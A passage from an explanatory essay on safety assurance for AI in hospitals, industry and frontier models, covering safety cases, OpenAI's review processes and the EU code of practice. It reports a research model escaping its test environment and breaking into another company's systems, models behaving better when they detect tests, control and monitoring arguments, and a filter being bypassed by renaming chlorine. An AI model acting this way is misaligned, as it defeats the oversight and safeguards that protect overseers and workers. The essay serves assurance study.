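NHS England's *Complying with NHS Digital clinical risk management standards*, a guide for developers, describes compliance as "legally required", which is stronger than a hospital's duty to "have regard to" the standards. A hospital should not use that difference to treat compliance as a matter of risk appetite. If it departs from a standard, it needs a reason it could defend to a coroner.

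### York's BIG argument

A risk register lists risks separately, but some decisions affect several of them at once. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, a paper from the University of York, sets out a way to handle this. BIG stands for balanced, integrated and grounded. A balanced argument considers safety alongside other ethical concerns, such as privacy and equity. An integrated argument connects the social, ethical and technical evidence. A grounded argument follows established safety practice, such as starting from hazards and putting more effort into larger risks.

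The argument has several levels, with an ethics argument at the top. Below it is a safety argument for each system, covering its hazards, users and any backups. Below that are arguments about the AI models. The researchers use AMLAS for models that have a specific purpose.

The ethics argument uses four principles from medicine: do good, do no harm, respect people's autonomy, and be just. Transparency supports all four. The claim about justice, which brings the others together, is that benefits, tolerable remaining risks and tolerable limits on autonomy are shared fairly among everyone affected. To support this claim, a team must show that no group bears risk without benefit and that the system does not entrench existing inequalities. The team must also justify any trade-offs.

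One of the York examples shows how a concern about harm can change the way a model is trained. An AI system for treating sepsis recommended doses of a drug that raises blood pressure. Sudden large changes in the dose can be dangerous, and the original model recommended them in 35% of cases, compared with 3% for clinicians treating the same patients. After the researchers added a penalty for such changes to the training process and changed the model's inputs, the figure fell to 8%. That was still nearly three times the clinicians' rate, so a safety assessor would want to know whether the extra changes were justified.

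The ethical level is less developed. The researchers acknowledge that there are few practical methods for turning ethical principles into specific requirements. They also mention critics who point out that robust evidence for safety cases of any kind is lacking. They accept that organisations adopt safety cases largely because the approach seems sensible, and adding ethics does not supply the missing evidence.

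### When more data would make patients safer

The hospital's supplier says that it could detect more deteriorations in the subgroup with more patient data, so the hospital has to weigh safety against privacy. The hospital works out four options, using estimates that it would have to test.

| Option | Missed by the model, per 100 | Unnoticed by everyone | Extra data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change nothing | 20 | 4 | None |
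| Use bed sensors | 5 | 1 | Breathing rate, deleted at discharge |
| Use bed sensors, GP records and location tags | 4 | 0.8 | Years of medical history, and movements around the hospital |
| Keep the model but have nurses check patients more often | 20 | 1 | A few more observations |

The last row assumes that nurses and NEWS2 would catch 95% of the model's misses, up from 80%.

The hospital has to change something, because four is over its limit. But UK data protection law limits it to the personal data it needs for its purpose, even when that purpose is safety. The GP records and location tags would prevent one more unnoticed deterioration every five years than the bed sensors alone. That might save a life, so the hospital should take it seriously, but it should first look for a less intrusive way to get the same benefit.

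The table includes one such option, which is to use bed sensors and have nurses check patients more often. This would leave 5 × 0.05 = 0.25 unnoticed deteriorations a year, far fewer than the most intrusive option. It would take more of nurses' time, and under the ALARP test the hospital must consider paying for that. The apparent conflict between safety and privacy is therefore partly due to the limited staffing budget.

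Training the new model also raises a problem under the York claim about justice, because the supplier would need recordings from patients who would go home before it was ready. Those patients would give up some privacy and get nothing in return. The hospital could ask for volunteers, remove identifying details and keep the recordings for a short time. In the assurance case, it should record its reasons, the options it rejected and the name of the person who made the decision, so that a patient or a regulator can challenge it.

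### Whether safety should cover more

People who favour a wider meaning of "safety" have good reasons. Engineers who had thought about equity might have looked sooner for the skin-tone error in pulse oximeters. A hazard study that considers only crashes, burns and explosions can easily miss psychological harm. Managers also tend to respond faster to the word "safety" than to "ethics", so the wider meaning can bring attention and money to otherwise neglected harms.

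The opposing worry is that safety engineering works because it is narrow. An engineer can set a limit for fatal bursts and design a valve to meet it, but nobody can do the same for dignity. If one argument covers everything, a team may spend its time on the concerns that are easier to write about, and reviewers may struggle to tell which claim would stop the project. Covering more subjects would not have helped the Nimrod team deal with the fire risk.

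The grounded part of the BIG argument is a partial answer. Hazards still lead to specific safety requirements, and the claim about justice covers only risks that are already tolerable, so sharing an intolerable risk fairly would not be enough. But the York researchers also treat safety as part of the whole ethics argument. If safety appears in everyone's section, a weakly managed organisation can end up with no one responsible for it.

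The better approach is to search widely for harms but keep separate rules for accepting each type. For example, a narrow hazard study might ignore the location tags because a plastic tag cannot injure anyone. Someone thinking about privacy would ask who could see the data, and might realise that a violent former partner who works at the hospital could use it to find a patient. That is a risk of injury, so it goes into the hazard log and has to meet the hospital's safety criteria. If the same data instead let a colleague see that a patient had visited the fertility clinic, the harm would still be serious, but it would belong in the privacy row.

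## General-purpose models: safety arguments without a certification regime

A press camera or a ward warning model has a defined job, so an assessor can ask what happens if it does that job badly. A general-purpose model, such as those behind ChatGPT, has no single intended use. The same model may write a poem, fix a program and draft a permit to open a pipe, and its developer cannot know which pipe will be opened or who will be near it.

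A general-purpose model is hard to evaluate through either AI assurance or formal safety assessment. An AI assurance provider can test only a few of the model's thousands of uses, and a safety engineer cannot look for hazards without knowing the use and the environment. Besides accidents, developers of the most capable models, known as frontier models, worry that someone might misuse a model to make a biological weapon, or that people might lose control of a model that pursues aims nobody intended.

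Failure rates are less informative about such harms. Valve failures are usually accidental, but a person who wants help with a weapon can keep rewording the request until the model answers, and then tell others which wording worked. A model may also recognise a test and behave differently. The rule that 3 ÷ *p* successful tests support a failure probability of *p* assumes that tests resemble real use, so even a million successful tests are weak evidence if the model behaves better whenever it detects one.

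### What developers and public institutes do

Developers start with capability evaluations, which measure what a model can do when testers try hard to get dangerous work out of it. A weaker attempt would make the model look safer than it is. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, found that leading developers' policies call for these evaluations during training, before deployment and after deployment. The policies also set conditions for halting development if safeguards are inadequate.

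Most of these policies link the results to thresholds. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company does not deploy a model that reaches the "High" threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. At "Critical", it must also have safeguards in place during development. In September 2026, OpenAI announced its first Critical model, Astra, in *Path to Astra*. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step.

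The thresholds determine when a developer needs safeguards, and a safety case is one way to argue that the safeguards are good enough. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that governments encourage companies to write and share them, and consider using them to check compliance with future regulation. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) made safety cases a research topic the same year. According to Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, its researchers have since drafted outlines for at least two kinds of argument:

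- **Inability:** The model cannot do enough damage to matter, even with skilled help. This is the simplest argument, but it stops working when models improve. OpenAI can no longer use it for Astra's hacking skills.
- **Control:** The model might try to cause harm, but restrictions and monitoring would stop it. This resembles putting a conventional monitor around an AI component.

AISI studies and tests models but does not license them, so a developer can publish a safety case without anyone outside the company having to accept it.

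### OpenAI's reviews in late 2026

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. A model must pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage, according to 日本時事新聞's Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026). Reviewers evaluate both the model and its safeguards. OpenAI tightened its requirements after a research model escaped its test environment in July and broke into another company's systems.

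During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring. It does not yet trust alignment alone, meaning training that makes a model behave as its developers intend, to prevent harm. Before employees start using the model for real work, where it has access to the internet, internal messages and source code, testers replay records of past programming jobs to see how it tends to behave. This is probably better evidence than an invented exam, because employees really set these tasks. Before public release, OpenAI runs more evaluations and publishes the results in a "system card". It also brings in outside testers for its most capable models.

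OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, call safety cases an "aspirational north star". The company wants structured safety documentation before any frontier model continues reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, but it does not claim that its documentation matches an aircraft maker's.

*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, by the Chinese journalist 卜, describes OpenAI's guidelines for reviewing a training run. After the training team writes its safety argument, a colleague writes a "dissent report" that looks for holes in the argument and estimates the risk separately. The training team has to reply. Auditors get enough access to check the argument, and a new problem that might invalidate it triggers a plan for pausing every affected run. OpenAI was still putting these guidelines into practice when it announced them. They add to its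 existing rules for deployment.

| Who | What they can do |
|---|---|
| Author of the dissent report | Challenge the argument and require a reply |
| Head of research or research vice-president, head of safety, and chief scientist | Each can veto a training run |
| Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders | Recommend safeguards for deployment |
| OpenAI's leadership | Approve or reject those recommendations |
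| Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board | Oversee the decisions, require more safeguards or halt a release |

IT之家's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026), another Chinese report, adds that managers in charge of a training run should answer for its safety argument in their performance reviews. That gives them a reason to take the argument seriously but may also make them reluctant to admit that it has failed.

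The board committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified in court that "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models", according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a group that campaigns for nonprofit control of OpenAI. These requests show that the committee is more than a formality, but outsiders cannot tell whether it should have made more of them.

Everyone in the table works for OpenAI or helps to govern it. That alone does not make the review worthless, since the Ministry of Defence also accepts risks from equipment it needs. But the ministry's contractors work to a published standard they cannot rewrite, whereas OpenAI sets its own thresholds. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reported that in August 2026 the company described its original framework, written mostly in December 2023, as obsolete for systems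 that can hack autonomously. OpenAI was right to revise rules that no longer fitted its models, but in a formal regime somebody else would have to agree to the new ones.

In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI announced in November 2026 that four outside organisations (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce) would evaluate alignment, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. The arrangements include rules on conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. Such access is rare in AI assurance, where clients often withhold what an assessor needs. The four organisations evaluate models but do not certify them.

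### EU duties for the most capable models

The EU AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk". This is risk that is specific to the most powerful models, can spread widely, and can seriously affect public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole (definition reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 55*). The law presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Ten thousand chips, each performing 10¹⁵ operations a second, would reach that threshold in about 12 days.

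CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists four duties for providers of these models. They must evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, track and report serious incidents, and keep the model secure. A voluntary code of practice explains how to do this, and companies that sign it have less paperwork than those that prove compliance in another way. The code's drafters said on artificialintelligenceact.eu that they assumed its safety chapter would apply to only about 5 to 15 providers. Providers of models released before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

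The code differs from product certification mainly in who decides whether a risk is acceptable. The maker of a press camera may need a notified body's certificate before selling it. Under the code's fourth commitment, as summarised by artificialintelligenceact.eu, the provider of a frontier model writes its own acceptance criteria, applies them and decides whether to proceed. The European Commission can later evaluate the model, restrict it or fine the provider, but there is no certificate for a buyer to ask for.

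According to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, signatories must have independent evaluators assess their models unless they can show that a model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies, or cannot find a qualified evaluator. Qualified evaluators are scarce, but the second exemption means that a model may go without outside scrutiny when it is too unusual for most evaluators to understand.

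OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company meets the code and a similar Californian law. It covers the risks of cyber attack, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control (OpenAI, 2026). A chatbot's omission of a valve from a permit fits none of these categories. OpenAI has also backed Californian bills on independent safety assessments and on standards for AI auditors, two things that a certification regime would need.

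### Criticism from safety engineers

Bloomfield and Rushby drew on their experience of critical systems, such as aircraft flight controls, at an AISI conference in November 2024. In their paper *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2024), they put four questions to developers who write safety frameworks.

Bloomfield and Rushby worried that developers defined the system under assessment too narrowly. A model that cannot open a valve on its own might do so if it has software tools and a user who trusts it. OpenAI has since widened its definition to include its employees' use of a model, which it treats as a separate stage with its own dangers.

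They also thought that developers had said too little about which risks are tolerable, and this criticism still applies. OpenAI's rule for a High model requires the risks to be "sufficiently" reduced, but reasonable people could disagree about whether they have been. The pressure vessel's designers, by contrast, had a target of one failure in 5,000 demands, which a reviewer could check.

Safety integrity levels require more rigorous development when the risk is greater. OpenAI's thresholds follow the same principle, since a model that reaches the Critical threshold needs safeguards while it is still in development.

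Critical systems require orders of magnitude more confidence than everyday ones, and the methods used for everyday systems cannot provide it. Bloomfield and Rushby say AI also lacks the theories that let engineers predict behaviour beyond what they have tested.

Feakins and colleagues are more critical of alignment researchers, who they argue have borrowed the safety case's name and reputation but left out much of its method. Habli is not neutral, having co-authored AMLAS, but the criticisms are specific enough to judge on their merits.

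They mainly complain that alignment researchers write safety cases about the decision to release a model and pay too little attention to how it was made. An aircraft engine's safety depends on years of careful design decisions as well as on tests, and firing birds at the blades is only one of many checks. OpenAI's September guidelines, which require a safety argument before training continues, partly address this objection.

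Feakins and colleagues also question the habit of counting only catastrophes, which an influential proposal by Clymer and colleagues defines as billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. This raises the question of whether a model that has learned the wrong goal is a hazard only when it could kill thousands. A developer can reasonably put its greatest effort into the worst outcomes, but a safety case limited to catastrophes would not cover the death of one fitter, which is the main thing to prevent at the chemical plant.

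Another fault is missing reasoning between evidence and claim. One AISI template supports the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyber attacks directly with evidence. If the evidence were that a model failed 50 hacking tasks, the template would also need an argument that those tasks represent real attacks and that a determined criminal would not get better results than the testers.

Clymer and colleagues suggested reviewing a safety case alongside a "risk case", which argues that the system is dangerous. Feakins and colleagues object that risk cases were meant to replace safety cases and that the Ministry of Defence rejected them. This objection is less convincing, because Haddon-Cave's "risk case" was largely a new name for a safety case, whereas Clymer and colleagues were proposing an opposing argument. Safety engineers already recommend counter-arguments, and OpenAI's dissent report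 puts the idea into practice.

### What transfers and what does not

Developers can reply that safety engineers built their methods for machines with known hazards and measurable failure rates. Nobody has decades of records on models that try to evade their monitors. OpenAI gives a related reason for treating safety cases as an aspiration, saying that each new level of capability brings complex behaviour not seen in earlier models. Feakins and colleagues concede part of this, as they expect many quantitative methods to struggle with frontier AI and doubt that formal verification can cope with large neural networks.

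ALARP calculations can give unusable results for general-purpose models. Feakins and colleagues point out that if a model had even a negligible chance of causing an existential catastrophe, the severity would seem to be infinite. Assigning the catastrophe a finite cost does not help much. At £2 million per life, the deaths of 8 billion people would cost £16,000 trillion, so a safeguard would be worth £16 million if it reduced the chance by one in a billion and £16 trillion if it reduced it by one in a thousand. Developers have no test that can distinguish between these two reductions.

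Much of formal safety assessment does not depend on failure rates. A developer can keep a hazard log, name the person who accepts each risk and reopen the argument when the model changes. Feakins and colleagues sketch this process for weapons risks. The developer records that the training data contains dangerous knowledge, trains the model to refuse harmful requests, adds further safeguards because that training is imperfect, and has a named person decide whether to accept the remaining risk. That person would still have no reliable estimate of the risk, but outsiders could see what the developer did and who took responsibility.

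Some alignment researchers doubt that a safety case is worth writing. Ryan Greenblatt, whom Feakins and colleagues cite, argues that safety cases distort people's thinking and that developers should concentrate on gathering evidence. The Nimrod team, which had decided in advance that its aircraft was safe, illustrates the danger. A developer with a release date is under similar pressure, so the dissent report and the vetoes matter more than the format of the argument.

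### A language model in the permit assistant

Suppose a software company builds the chemical plant's permit-to-work assistant on a frontier model. The plant receives the developer's system card, which has a few hundred pages of good results. This is not evidence that the permits are safe. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) states that its safety chapter is relevant only to providers of models and not to AI systems, so the developer can comply fully with the code without anyone assessing the assistant.

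| Developer's evidence | What it supports | What the plant must still show |
|---|---|---|
| Tests for help with weapons and cyber attacks | The model is less likely to help a malicious employee | Nothing here concerns missing valves, so the plant must test for those |
| Filters that block dangerous requests | Fewer harmful answers | The filters do not block permits for toxic chemicals, and staff have a manual procedure if they do |
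| Alignment tests, such as whether the model evades restrictions | The model usually respects limits | The permit system prevents the assistant from approving a permit or switching off a gas detector |
| General accuracy scores | The model is worth trying | It lists the right isolations using this plant's drawings and pipe names |
| Monitoring for misuse | The developer may spot an attacker's account | Supervisors catch omissions, and fitters report near misses |

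The row on filters is easy to overlook, but a safeguard meant to stop people from making chemical weapons could also refuse to draft a permit for work on a chlorine pipe. That refusal is harmless if the supervisor writes the permit by hand, but dangerous if someone gets round it by calling the chlorine "process gas" and the permit then omits the breathing apparatus. The plant should therefore test the model by asking it to draft a permit for every hazardous substance on the site.

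The alignment row calls for a technical barrier. The plant can give the assistant an account that has no power to approve anything. A supplier might instead instruct the model never to approve a permit and point to the developer's good test results, but the restricted account is simpler, and OpenAI itself does not rely on alignment alone during research.

To test whether the assistant omits isolations, the plant could have it redraft past permits and ask engineers to compare the results with a checked list. If it drafts 300 representative permits without an omission, the plant can be 95% confident that the omission rate is no higher than 1%. The true rate has to be much lower than 1% for the assistant to have a good chance of passing. At 0.1%, it would pass about 74% of the time. The 300 permits should cover rare jobs, such as an unusual shutdown, as well as routine pump repairs. The plant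 also has to measure how many of the remaining omissions its supervisors catch, because the developer cannot know that.

The plant may struggle to get even the developer's share of the evidence. The AI Act requires model providers to give documentation to companies that build the model into their own systems (Hogan Lovells, *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models*, 2024). Here that company is the software supplier, so the plant should write its own access into the purchase contract. The contract should also give the plant notice before the model changes and the right to keep the old version until it has repeated the tests.

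Some faults will be too rare to notice at a single site. Suppose 1,000 plants each issue 2,000 permits a year with the same assistant, and an update raises the omission rate by 0.1 percentage points. That produces 2,000 more faulty drafts a year, but only two at each plant, which a site manager could easily attribute to chance. The developer will not notice either, because it cannot tell from the text of a permit that a valve is missing. The software company is best placed to find the problem, if its contracts require every plant to report omissions, including those that supervisors catch.
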